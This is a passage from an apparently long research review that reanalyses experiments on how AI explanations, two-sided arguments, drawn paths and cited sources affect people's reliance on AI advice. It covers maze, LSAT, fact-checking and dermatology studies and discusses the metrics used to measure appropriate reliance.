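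The break-even share of 44% is also imprecise. The study's standard errors are consistent with a harm of about 2 to 8 points when the AI was wrong. If the gain was 6.3 points, the break-even share would be 24% with a harm of 2 points and 56% with a harm of 8 points.

The calculation assumes that the two effects stay the same as *p* changes, but they may not. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Dunning and others in which people relied too much on a highly skilled AI and too little on a less skilled one. The medical students knew their AI was right more than 70% of the time. Students who knew it was usually wrong might have read the explanations much more sceptically, or ignored them.

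A better model's remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, and its explanations for them may be more convincing. The formula is fairly safe for estimating what would happen at 70% or 80% instead of 73%. To learn about 95%, researchers should run the experiment at 95%, or at least run it with two different shares and check whether the effects stay the same.

Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally, though in practice one often seems worse than the other. Suppose a checkability study found the same two effects, and accepting a wrong answer was three times as bad as rejecting a right one. The harm would then count as 14.7 instead of 4.9, and the break-even share would rise from 44% to 70%.

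### Opposite behaviour can produce the same accuracy

Schoeffer and colleagues describe a case in which an AI gets 7 of 10 two-option questions right and a judge accepts 7 of its recommendations. If the judge accepts the 7 right ones, all ten final answers are correct. But the judge could also reach 7 acceptances by accepting four right ones and all three wrong ones, and then only 40% of the final answers would be correct.

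If the AI is right 70% of the time, a judge who accepts 70% of its recommendations at random can expect to make the correct decision 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Accepting more at random would raise that figure, because the AI is right more than half the time.

Schoeffer and colleagues use this to construct two imaginary explanations that look equally good. In both cases the AI is right 70% of the time, and judges without an explanation accept half of its recommendations at random. The table restates their example as acceptance rates.

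| | Acceptance on right answers | Acceptance on wrong answers | Overall acceptance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| First explanation | 43% | 0% | 30% | 60% |
| Second explanation | 86% | 100% | 90% | 60% |

Both explanations raise accuracy by ten points. With the first, judges catch all of the AI's errors but also reject many of its right answers, while with the second they catch none of the errors. Reporting only accuracy would make the two explanations look equally effective.

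Something like the second explanation, though less extreme, appeared in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. In the experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that drew on both photographs and technical specifications, and some of them could see what the AI had concluded from each source. The researchers picked the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two sources agreed, so agreement didn't make an answer more likely to be right. People still followed the AI more when they could see that the sources agreed, but seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions. When an AI is right three quarters of the time, following it more often in this way tends to raise the total score, and the total wouldn't show that people had responded to a signal unrelated to whether the AI was right.

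Readers can sometimes recover the two rates from a paper that doesn't report them. For a task with two options, they need only the overall accuracy, the overall acceptance rate and the AI's accuracy. The share of all answers that were both right and accepted is:

(accuracy + acceptance + *p* − 100%) / 2

Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment is a convenient test of the formula because they published separate acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions. The AI was right 87% of the time. People who saw only its predictions accepted 64.4% of them and were right 61.9% of the time. The formula gives 56.65% as the share of all predictions that were both right and accepted, and dividing by 87% gives an acceptance rate of 65.1% on right predictions. The rest of the accepted predictions, 7.75% of the total, were wrong, and dividing by 13% gives an acceptance rate of 59.6% on wrong predictions.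 The published rates are 65.1% and 60.0%.

The method is sensitive to rounding when the AI makes few errors. In this example, a one-point mistake in the accuracy figure would move the estimate for wrong answers by about four points.

Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a single score, from 0 to 1, for the quality of reliance. It measures where the judges' accuracy falls between the lowest and highest values possible at their overall acceptance rate. They say the AI's accuracy doesn't influence this score, which would make it suitable for comparing different studies, but their formulas don't support this. If the AI is right 70% of the time, a judge who accepts 20% of recommendations at random scores 0.7, while one who accepts 90% at random scores 0.3, even though neither can tell right from wrong. An explanation that only made people accept more answers would therefore lower the score, which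 people might mistake for worse judgment. Reporting separate acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations is less elegant but avoids this problem.

### Do arguments on both sides work better?

Palod and colleagues concluded that, of the output formats they tested, only arguments for and against an answer helped judges tell right answers from wrong ones. This would be very useful if true, since a language model can write such arguments for almost anything.

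The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 answered the science problems. GPT-4o-mini summarized R1's reasoning traces, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided and two-sided arguments afterwards. Each judge first said whether they knew the answer to a problem, might solve it given time, or couldn't solve it. They then saw the AI's answer in their assigned format and decided whether it was correct.

| Output format | Acceptance on right answers | Acceptance on wrong answers | Accuracy | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
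|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Summary of reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Rationale for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |

The accuracies come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different figures for four of the five formats, such as 53.8% for the bare answer. Half of the answers were right, so accuracy should equal 50% plus half the acceptance gap, and only the appendix figures match this for every format.

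The acceptance gap was wider with all four explanation formats than with the answer alone, and it was equally wide with full traces and two-sided arguments.

Palod and colleagues say that traces push people towards accepting answers indiscriminately, and that only two-sided arguments led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones. But indiscriminate acceptance would have raised acceptance of wrong answers too, and the full traces raised only acceptance of right answers. The trace summaries raised acceptance of right answers by 5.6 points and rejection of wrong ones by 3.2 points, so two-sided arguments weren't the only format to improve both.

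Judges who saw the two-sided format accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as judges who saw only the answer. But they accepted 7.3 percentage points more of the right answers and 7.3 points fewer of the wrong ones. Researchers would hope to see this pattern from an explanation that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones without making them more trusting or suspicious overall.

But chance could easily produce a pattern like this. Each rate comes from about 100 rulings, so the standard error of a difference between two formats is about 7 points. The drop of 7.3 points in accepted errors is about one standard error, and the increase of 3.8 points with one-sided rationales is about half of one. That increase is the study's only sign that any explanation led people to accept more errors than the bare answer did.

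In addition, half of all the rulings on wrong answers concern just two mistakes. Four of each judge's eight problems were the same for everyone, which makes the formats easier to compare, and two of those four had wrong answers. The other four problems were drawn at random. If the model happened to write an unusually good argument against one of the two shared mistakes, the two-sided format would look better in general than it really is.

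### What the significance tests compared

The study's appendix contains tests that allow for differences between people and between problems. Each test compares another format with the two-sided arguments, so none compares the traces, the summaries or the one-sided rationales with the answer alone.

That leaves most of the paper's headline claim untested. Palod and colleagues state that traces and one-sided rationales significantly increased misplaced trust compared with showing only the answer, but they report no test of this comparison. On their own measure, both formats produced less misplaced trust than the answer alone.

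Two of the twelve tests on judgments were significant. Judges were more accurate with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone (*p* = .032), and they were more likely to accept wrong answers with one-sided rationales than with two-sided arguments (*p* = .017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for twelve tests, which would require *p* below about .004. There was no sign of a difference in accuracy between two-sided arguments and full traces (*p* = .933).

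There is reason to be careful with the first result's p-value of .032. A simple comparison of the two accuracies gives a difference of 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +17.0, which isn't significant. Accounting for each judge's eight rulings normally makes this kind of estimate less precise, but here the estimate became more precise.

The paper also splits the results by how well judges said they knew each problem. Among those who might have solved it given time, accuracy was 47.4% with the answer alone and 64.0% with two-sided arguments. Among those who said they knew the answer, it was 80.0% with the answer alone and 61.5% with two-sided arguments. Perhaps a list of possible mistakes helps judges who are unsure but causes needless doubt in those who aren't. But few judges knew the answers, so the second comparison probably involves no more than a few dozen rulings in each format.

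The arguments suggest why this format might have mixed effects. The model was prompted to give reasons why an answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect, in up to 250 words each, whether or not the answer was right. In one example in the paper, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The case against its answer lists mistakes that someone could have made, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or forgetting a factor of one half, but the AI had made none of them. A judge who can't do the integral can't tell this list from one that includes a real mistake.

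When an answer is wrong, the model's argument against it may identify the actual error, which could make the format very valuable. A follow-up study could measure how often this happens by having experts mark which arguments against wrong answers identify the real problem. If most don't, any benefit must come from something else, such as a general reminder that the AI can be wrong.

### Why "false trust" makes the bare answer look worst

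The last column of the table shows what Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of the answers a judge accepted that were wrong. Acceptance on wrong answers is the share of all wrong answers that the judge accepted. The two measures are easy to confuse, but they rank the formats differently.

Judges who saw only the answer accepted 54.2% of wrong answers, fewer than the 58.0% with one-sided rationales. Yet they had the highest false trust of any group, at 47.3% compared with 43.9%. The reason is that the measure also depends on how many right answers people accept. With half the answers right, it works out as follows:

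- Answer only: 54.2 / (54.2 + 60.4) = 47.3%
- Rationale for the answer: 58.0 / (58.0 + 74.0) = 43.9%

The one-sided rationale led people to accept a few more wrong answers and many more right ones, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of all the answers they accepted. A format can therefore lower false trust, measured as that share, even though people accept more wrong answers.

Palod and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the bare answer did badly because judges with limited knowledge couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. This explanation is correct but incomplete. If judges can't tell them apart, false trust equals the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, however many the judges accept. In this study that share was 50%, close to the bare answer's false trust of 47.3%.

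It also means that false trust figures depend on the AI's accuracy as well as the explanation. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, and judges had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust would have been 9.1% for the bare answer and 8.0% for the one-sided rationale. Someone comparing those figures with the originals might think people had become much more careful.

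False trust is useful to a person who has just accepted an answer because it estimates how likely that answer is to be wrong, provided that their AI is about as accurate as the one in the study. Comparisons between formats must also report the two acceptance rates, because false trust on its own rewards extreme caution. A judge who accepts one correct answer and rejects everything else has a false trust of zero.

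### Scores based on initial answers

When judges record an initial answer, researchers can score only the cases in which the AI could have changed something. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two scores of this kind:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person started out wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person ended up right.
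- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person started out right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stayed right.

Each measure would ideally be 100%. The measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. If both were wrong and the person then found the right answer, Schemmer and colleagues regard that as a different process from reliance.

The researchers tested the scores on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer, and then answered again. About half of the participants also saw the words that the LIME method picked out as having influenced the AI most.

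With these highlights, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9% (*p* = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could well be chance (*p* = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights didn't just make people follow the AI more often, because that would also have significantly reduced self-reliance.

This is one of the more encouraging results in the literature, but failing to detect a drop in self-reliance doesn't show that there wasn't one. The uncertainty in the figures allows for a drop of about ten points, as large as the gain on the other measure. To support the conclusion, the researchers would need to test whether the gain was larger than the loss.

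It helps to turn the second score around and look at how often people switched to the AI's answer:

| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 |
| Recommendation and highlights | 38.9% | 30.6% | 8.3 |

People who saw only the recommendation kept their own answers about 70% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. Their high self-reliance seems much more likely to reflect this general tendency, although Schemmer and colleagues take it as a sign that these people could recognise wrong advice. A high score on one of the two measures can't be interpreted without the other.

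The difference grew by almost seven points with the highlights. If the two estimates are roughly independent, the standard error of that change is about six points. So the highlights may have helped people tell good advice from bad, but the study is too small to be sure.

Part of the reason is that these scores leave out much of the data. Each person saw eight wrong recommendations and initially judged about half of those reviews correctly, so a typical self-reliance score is based on about four reviews. Someone who initially judged all eight incorrectly has no score. A study that uses these measures needs more people, or more questions, than one that compares acceptance rates.

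Researchers don't yet agree on which scores to use. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 experiments that used objective measures of whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten used one conception of appropriate reliance, ten used another, and two used a third. Raees and Papangelis excluded many other studies because they measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changed answers.

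Raees and Papangelis also counted how the designs tested in these studies, such as explanations, affected appropriate reliance. Seven studies found an improvement, five found harm, and six found no clear effect. This tally is hard to interpret because the studies weren't measuring the same thing. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing the raw counts for every combination of initial answer, AI answer and final answer, so that anyone can calculate whichever score they prefer.

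### Accepting too often, or accepting the wrong answers

People who accept many wrong answers might be accepting too many answers overall, or they might be accepting a sensible number but choosing the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues developed a way to separate these two problems, using cases where the person and the AI disagree.

Imagine that a judge and an AI disagree on 100 questions with two options each. The AI is right on 60, so the judge's own answer is right on the other 40. The judge ends up following the AI on 70 questions:

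| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge follows the AI | 45 | 25 |
| Judge keeps own answer | 15 | 15 |

The judge scores 60 points, 45 from following the AI when it was right and 15 from ignoring it when it was wrong. Someone who always knew when to follow the AI would do so only on the 60 questions it got right and would score 100, 40 points more than the judge.

To find out why, we can imagine an ideal judge who must also follow the AI on exactly 70 questions but can choose which ones. This judge would pick all 60 on which the AI was right, plus 10 on which it was wrong, and score 90. So following the AI too often loses 10 points, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 30 points are lost by misjudging which questions to follow it on, which they call discrimination loss.

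They then divide both losses by the most anyone could gain from having two sources of answers. Following the AI every time would score 60 and perfect choices would score 100, so there are 40 points to gain. Reliance loss is 25% of those 40 points and discrimination loss is 75%.

By the usual definition, this judge overrelied on the AI 25 times, but a warning to trust it less could lower the judge's score. Suppose the warning makes the judge stop following the AI on 10 of the 70 questions, chosen at random. On average, the judge loses 6.4 right answers and gains 3.6, so the score falls from 60 to about 57. This happens even though the judge makes fewer overreliance errors and now follows the AI exactly as often as the ideal judge would.

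Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in the LSAT data from Bansal and colleagues. In every condition, people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but nearly all the loss was discrimination loss. Explanations didn't significantly reduce the overreliance or the discrimination loss.

Bansal and colleagues suggested that explanations failed to improve accuracy because they led people to rely on the AI too much. People did accept more of the AI's mistakes when they saw an explanation, but the reanalysis suggests that making them less trusting in general would have achieved little, and that they needed help seeing which answers were wrong.

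"Overreliance" therefore has two meanings, and papers often switch between them. It can mean accepting a particular wrong answer, or a habit of following the AI more often than is wise. Accepting a wrong answer doesn't prove that someone has the habit. Guo and colleagues point out that people with AI help often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. Yet papers about such people often report overreliance as the main problem, because most of the participants' errors came from accepting wrong answers.

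The two losses can also move in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and others in which lay people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some participants made a prediction before seeing the AI's. They relied on the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

The method has two weaknesses that affect how to interpret the LSAT result. Participants in that experiment never recorded an initial answer, so the analysis substitutes one drawn from the range of human answers to each question. The analysis also assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's, although an LSAT question has two other options.

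The ideal judge is also a tough standard, because in the main analysis it effectively learns from the data who was right on each question, which no real person could do. Compared with this judge, anyone who follows the AI about as often as they should will seem to have only a discrimination problem. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a less knowledgeable ideal judge, who could only learn patterns across groups of similar questions, and reached the same conclusions. The finding that reliance loss was small is therefore fairly solid, but it is much less clear how much of the discrimination loss a better explanation could remove.

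Discrimination loss also cannot rank output formats by itself. A judge who follows the AI on all 100 questions in the example has a discrimination loss of zero, because the judge is not choosing which answers to follow. All 40 points count as reliance loss. An explanation that persuaded everyone to accept every answer would therefore appear to have made people able to spot errors, when they had stopped trying.

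## When explanations help people catch errors

Explanations sometimes help people catch an AI's mistakes. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the AI's answer is correct.

### A person can check a path but not a feature weight

Their main example is a maze. Someone has to decide whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and the AI answers yes. With only this answer, the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws a path, the person can check whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. If it does, the answer is certainly right.

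Computer scientists have studied many problems in which finding a solution takes far longer than checking one. For example, it can take a very long time to colour the points of a large network in three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

Feature weights don't allow this kind of check. Suppose an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend and shows that the defendant's age contributed most to the prediction. This describes how the model reached its answer, but the person still can't tell whether the defendant will reoffend. The prediction may be wrong even if the reasons look sensible, and a person who finds them silly has to work out the answer from scratch, because the prediction may still be right. Fok and Weld acknowledge that an explanation can sometimes expose a blatant fault, such as a lung cancer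 diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, but they think such cases are rare.

How much people can verify from an explanation also depends on the question. If the drawn path crosses a wall, the person knows that this path fails, but a different one might still exist. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one of them does little to show that it is the closest. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit, though they didn't test this. The same problem could arise in any multiple-choice question if the explanation covers only the recommended option.

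The person must also know enough to recognise a correct solution. Fok and Weld borrow this point from psychology. In 1986, Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis found that a group working on mathematical problems needed only one member with the right answer, as long as that member could demonstrate it to the others.

### Does the theory fit the evidence too well?

Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments. For each one, they recorded whether the explanation let the person verify the AI's recommendation and whether the person and the AI performed better together than either did alone.

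| Did the explanation allow verification? | Did the pair outperform both? | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but it also did so without explanations | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The five successes involved trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people discussed with a language model. None of the 29 results contradicts the theory.

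This perfect fit is less impressive than it looks, because Fok and Weld filled in both columns themselves and give no rule for deciding what allows verification. Knowing how each experiment turned out could have influenced them. Two of their classifications show how much room there was for judgment. Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people written arguments to help them answer multiple-choice questions about long documents, which Fok and Weld classified as not allowing verification. Samuel Bowman and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions but let people question a language model, which Fok and Weld classified as allowing verification. Being able to ask questions may well help, but a chatbot's replies aren't obviously easier to verify than a written argument.

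The claim that verifiable explanations help people catch errors becomes circular if an explanation is judged verifiable because it helped. To avoid this, researchers could have experts decide before the experiment whether each explanation contains enough information to confirm or refute the answer, and time how long the check takes.

In one of the table's sources, Bansal and colleagues found that highlighted phrases in book reviews helped people resist the AI's errors. This fits poorly with Fok and Weld's argument that people can't use highlights to verify whether a review is positive.

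### Checking has to be worth the effort

Even a fully verifiable explanation won't help people who don't bother to check it. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They can accept the AI's answer without effort, solve the task themselves, or check the AI's work. An explanation makes checking more attractive only if it makes checking much easier than solving the task.

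Suppose each correctly solved maze pays 50 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepts every answer earns 40 cents per maze on average, and someone who catches and corrects every error earns 50, so checking is worth at most 10 cents per maze. If each maze pays one cent, checking is worth at most a fifth of a cent. Checking is also worth less as the AI improves. If the AI is right 98% of the time, checking is worth at most one cent per maze, even when each maze pays 50 cents.

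Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, one of them correct, and the grid was 10 by 10 (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). The "AI" was a simulation that chose the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people managed alone in pilot studies. Some people saw only its choice, and others also saw a path to that exit drawn on the maze. When the choice was wrong, the path went through a wall.

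The table gives the main results. The estimates appear to be differences in log-odds, a common scale for yes-or-no outcomes, so the last column converts them to odds ratios. A ratio of 5.7 means that someone who accepted half of the wrong answers in the first condition would accept about 15% in the second.

| Conditions compared | Mazes | Estimate (95% interval) | Ratio of the odds of accepting a wrong answer |
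|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only, drawn path | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 |
| Recommendation only, drawn path | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 |
| Recommendation only, drawn path | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 |
| Recommendation only, drawn path (new experiment with bonuses) | Hard | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) | 12 |
| Written directions, drawn path | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 5.1 |
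| Written directions, drawn path | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 |
| Bonus of 1 cent, bonus of 50 cents | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 |

The drawn path clearly reduced overreliance in hard mazes, and the result held in a second experiment with 114 new participants. This is some of the best evidence that an explanation can help people catch errors without extra pressure to think.

The account's central prediction, that explanations help more as the task gets harder, is less certain. Vasconcelos and colleagues say the first experiment confirmed that the path made no difference in easy mazes, but the interval for easy mazes is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in hard mazes. The hard and easy estimates differ by only about one and a half standard errors. There was also hardly any overreliance to reduce in easy mazes. Without a path, the odds of accepting a wrong answer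 were about 50 times higher in medium mazes than in easy ones.

The written directions are especially relevant to designing output formats. They described the AI's route in words, such as "left, up, right", so they contained the same information as the drawn path, but people had to trace each step onto the maze to use them. They were no better than the recommendation alone at any level of difficulty. People could in principle verify both formats equally well, but only the drawn path was easy to verify. This comparison wasn't randomised, though, because the researchers recruited the written-directions group later and compared it with the earlier participants.

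The researchers also tried to make errors impossible to miss by turning the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw these paths accepted a wrong answer, which supports the common-sense view that people don't follow advice they know is wrong. This offers little help in designing real systems, because software that could detect a path crossing a wall could also avoid recommending that exit.

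In the last experiment, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's recommendation and earning less for solving it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to measure how much people would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions. They therefore valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work.

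The main limitation is that the simulated explanations were perfect. The path shown crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong and never when it was right. A language model's argument has no such clear sign of error, and a reader may find nothing wrong with it even if the answer is false. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations are rarely so ideal.

The effort of checking may also explain why *PaperTrail*, a more realistic tool that linked an AI's claims to evidence in scientific papers, lowered people's trust but not their reliance. The 26 researchers who tried it appreciated the detail but found the interface cluttered, and they had limited time. The study measured how much they edited the AI's text, not whether they found mistakes, so it can't show whether the tool improved their judgment.

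### The LSAT experiment in which explanations worked

The strongest evidence that ordinary written explanations can help comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In its LSAT experiment, 80 science and engineering students, in four groups of 20, answered ten difficult four-option questions. GPT-5 was right on six of them. The researchers paid the students for each right answer.

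| What students saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Recommendation and GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Recommendation and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Recommendation and GPT-5's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

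GPT-5's explanations improved students' accuracy by about 27 points when the model was right and by 20 points when it was wrong. Students who saw the explanations were more accurate overall than GPT-5, which was right on 60% of the questions.

The second column measures what the researchers call error recovery. Each question had four options, so students could reject GPT-5's wrong answer and still pick another wrong one. These figures therefore don't give the acceptance gap, but others can calculate it from the individual responses, which the researchers have published.

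#### What did the explanations argue for?

The most important detail, given in the paper's appendix, is that the researchers asked GPT-5 to describe each of the four options rather than defend its answer. They asked for one or two sentences per option on what it stated and how it related to the argument in the question. They showed students the text unedited.

When GPT-5 recommended a wrong answer, students could also read a short analysis of the right one. GPT-5 presumably made its recommended answer sound best, but students still had information they could use to disagree. This format is much closer to arguments for several answers than to a one-sided rationale, and it resembles Fok and Weld's suggestion of drawing a path to every exit.

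The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' 2021 experiment and appear to have covered only the recommended answer. They were therefore shorter and narrower than GPT-5's, which covered all four options. That broader coverage could account for the entire difference, so the comparison can't show that a language model explains LSAT questions better than an expert.

#### Why did the result differ from 2021?

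In 2021, explanations of the recommended LSAT answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Covering all the options probably best accounts for the different result in 2026, but the studies also differed in many other ways. The 2021 comparison group saw an informative confidence score, whereas the main comparison group in 2026 saw only an answer. Confidence scores might not have helped much in 2026, because GPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

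The students may also have had more to gain from the explanations. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions. They required good English but didn't test it, and many of the students, who were apparently at an Israeli university, may not have been native English speakers. A plain summary of each option could have helped them understand the question, whatever GPT-5 recommended.

A second experiment in the same paper, which used visual puzzles, had a very different result. Students picked the missing picture in a grid from eight options, with answers and written explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They chose its answer 84.2% of the time when it was right, but found the right answer only 16.2% of the time when it was wrong. The latter rate was the lowest of any format, and people who saw probabilities managed 37.5%, but the differences between formats were not statistically significant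 (*p* = 0.055).

The researchers suggest that words explain pictures poorly because readers have to translate them back into shapes. That fits well with the failure of written directions in the mazes. But the two experiments also differed in how many options the explanations covered. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain only the best choice, and error recovery was poor. Error recovery was good in the other experiment, where the explanations covered every option. The puzzle groups also saw different puzzles and answers from different models, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

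#### How strong is the evidence?

The gain in overall accuracy was large and statistically significant against each of the other groups. The evidence that explanations helped students catch errors is weaker. Each group made 80 decisions on wrong recommendations. Students who saw GPT-5's explanations chose the right answer 38 times, compared with 22 for those who saw only the recommendation. If the decisions were independent, this gain of 20 percentage points would have a 95% interval from about 5 to 35.

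But those decisions covered only four questions, so a single explanation that revealed the right answer could have produced the whole average gain. The paper also reports the same test statistic for error recovery as for overall accuracy, which is probably a copying mistake, so its significance test for recovery isn't reliable.

The experiment is a counterexample to the claim that written explanations never help people correct an AI. It also poses a problem for the verifiability theory, because Fok and Weld had put LSAT explanations among those that don't allow verification. They could reply that explaining every option does allow it. That may be true, but testing it would take an experiment with more questions, in which GPT-5 explains either every option or only the one it recommends, at the same total length.

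### Sources can help if people can find the truth in them

A link to a source can also make an answer checkable. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared links with written explanations in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI called Theta gave a yes or no answer to each question and was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

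| What came with the answer | Acceptance on right answers | Acceptance on wrong answers | Acceptance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The gaps are negative because the researchers used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. The wrong answers to these questions tended to sound more plausible than the right ones.

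Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, widening the gap by 16 points. Explanations increased acceptance of both, and Kim and colleagues conclude that they encourage overreliance. However, the increase on wrong answers was only 4.6 points, which could be chance, and the increase on right answers was larger, so the gap widened slightly. The last row is clearer evidence of overreliance. When people already had sources, adding an explanation increased their acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points, undoing most of the benefit of the sources.

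Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked got the answer right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference may simply reflect more careful people clicking more.

The sources in this experiment were also unusually good. They were real pages, relevant to the question and mostly accurate, so someone who read them could often discover that Theta was wrong. Fake or irrelevant links wouldn't help people discover this, and might still make an answer look trustworthy.

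#### Reading passages instead of an explanation

An older experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true or false, using claims that other people had written to be deceptive. Some participants saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, some saw an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, and some saw both. Those who saw the Wikipedia paragraphs could read them without clicking a link.

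| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| AI's answer and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Both | 87% | 43% |

People who read only the paragraphs did much better on the claims that the AI got wrong than people who read only the explanation, but they took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one. People who read both took slightly longer still, and they weren't significantly more accurate on the AI's errors than people who read only the explanation.

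Si and colleagues conclude that reading the passages is more reliable, but overall accuracy was almost the same whether people read the passages or the explanation. People who read the explanation were 8 points more accurate than those who read the passages when the AI was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. With those differences, the two groups would be equally accurate if the AI were right about 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right on 78% of the claims.

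The experiment also can't show that the explanations caused the overreliance, because no group saw the AI's answer without an explanation. People who read only the paragraphs didn't see the answer. With 16 people per group, the estimates for the AI's errors are also rough.

### A citation can make a wrong answer look verified

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* shows what may happen when a source seems to support a wrong answer. The AI's sources were short extracts from guidelines and a textbook. Before deciding whether to change their answers to the dermatology questions, the 46 physicians judged whether each extract contained enough information to support the AI's answer.

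The table covers the cases in which either the physician's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both.

| Physician's view of the extracts | AI right: physician adopted its answer | AI wrong: physician gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |

Most physicians abandoned a right answer when they thought the extracts supported a wrong one. The paper suggests that they treated relevant extracts as conclusive. An extract can be about the right disease and drug without establishing that the AI has chosen the right treatment.

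The numbers of wrong answers are small, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. Its cause is unclear because the researchers didn't randomly assign supportive citations. The physicians made the ratings themselves after seeing the AI's answer, and some may have rated the extracts highly because they were already persuaded. The study also had no group that saw answers without citations, so it can't show that citations made physicians easier to mislead.

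The physicians' ratings gave some indication of whether the AI was right. On the questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of the three saw support for its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. It was therefore reasonable to follow supported answers more often.

Physicians may have been too suspicious of unsupported recommendations. In the 75 cases in the first row of the table, the AI was right 50 times and the physician 25 times. Physicians mostly kept their own answers and ended up right in only 40 cases. Across the whole table, always following the AI would have produced 171 right answers, while physicians reached 141. Blind acceptance still wouldn't be a good medical policy, because it would also have replaced all 48 answers that physicians had right and the AI had wrong, and some of those errors might be dangerous. But distrusting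 citations wouldn't have helped these physicians much either. They needed a better way to tell conclusive extracts from merely relevant ones.

The good result for sources in the experiment by Kim and colleagues may be compatible with this. Their links led to whole web pages, which often contained facts that contradicted a wrong answer, whereas the physicians saw short extracts that the AI had picked out while producing its answer. A source can help a person reject a wrong answer only if it contains evidence against it.

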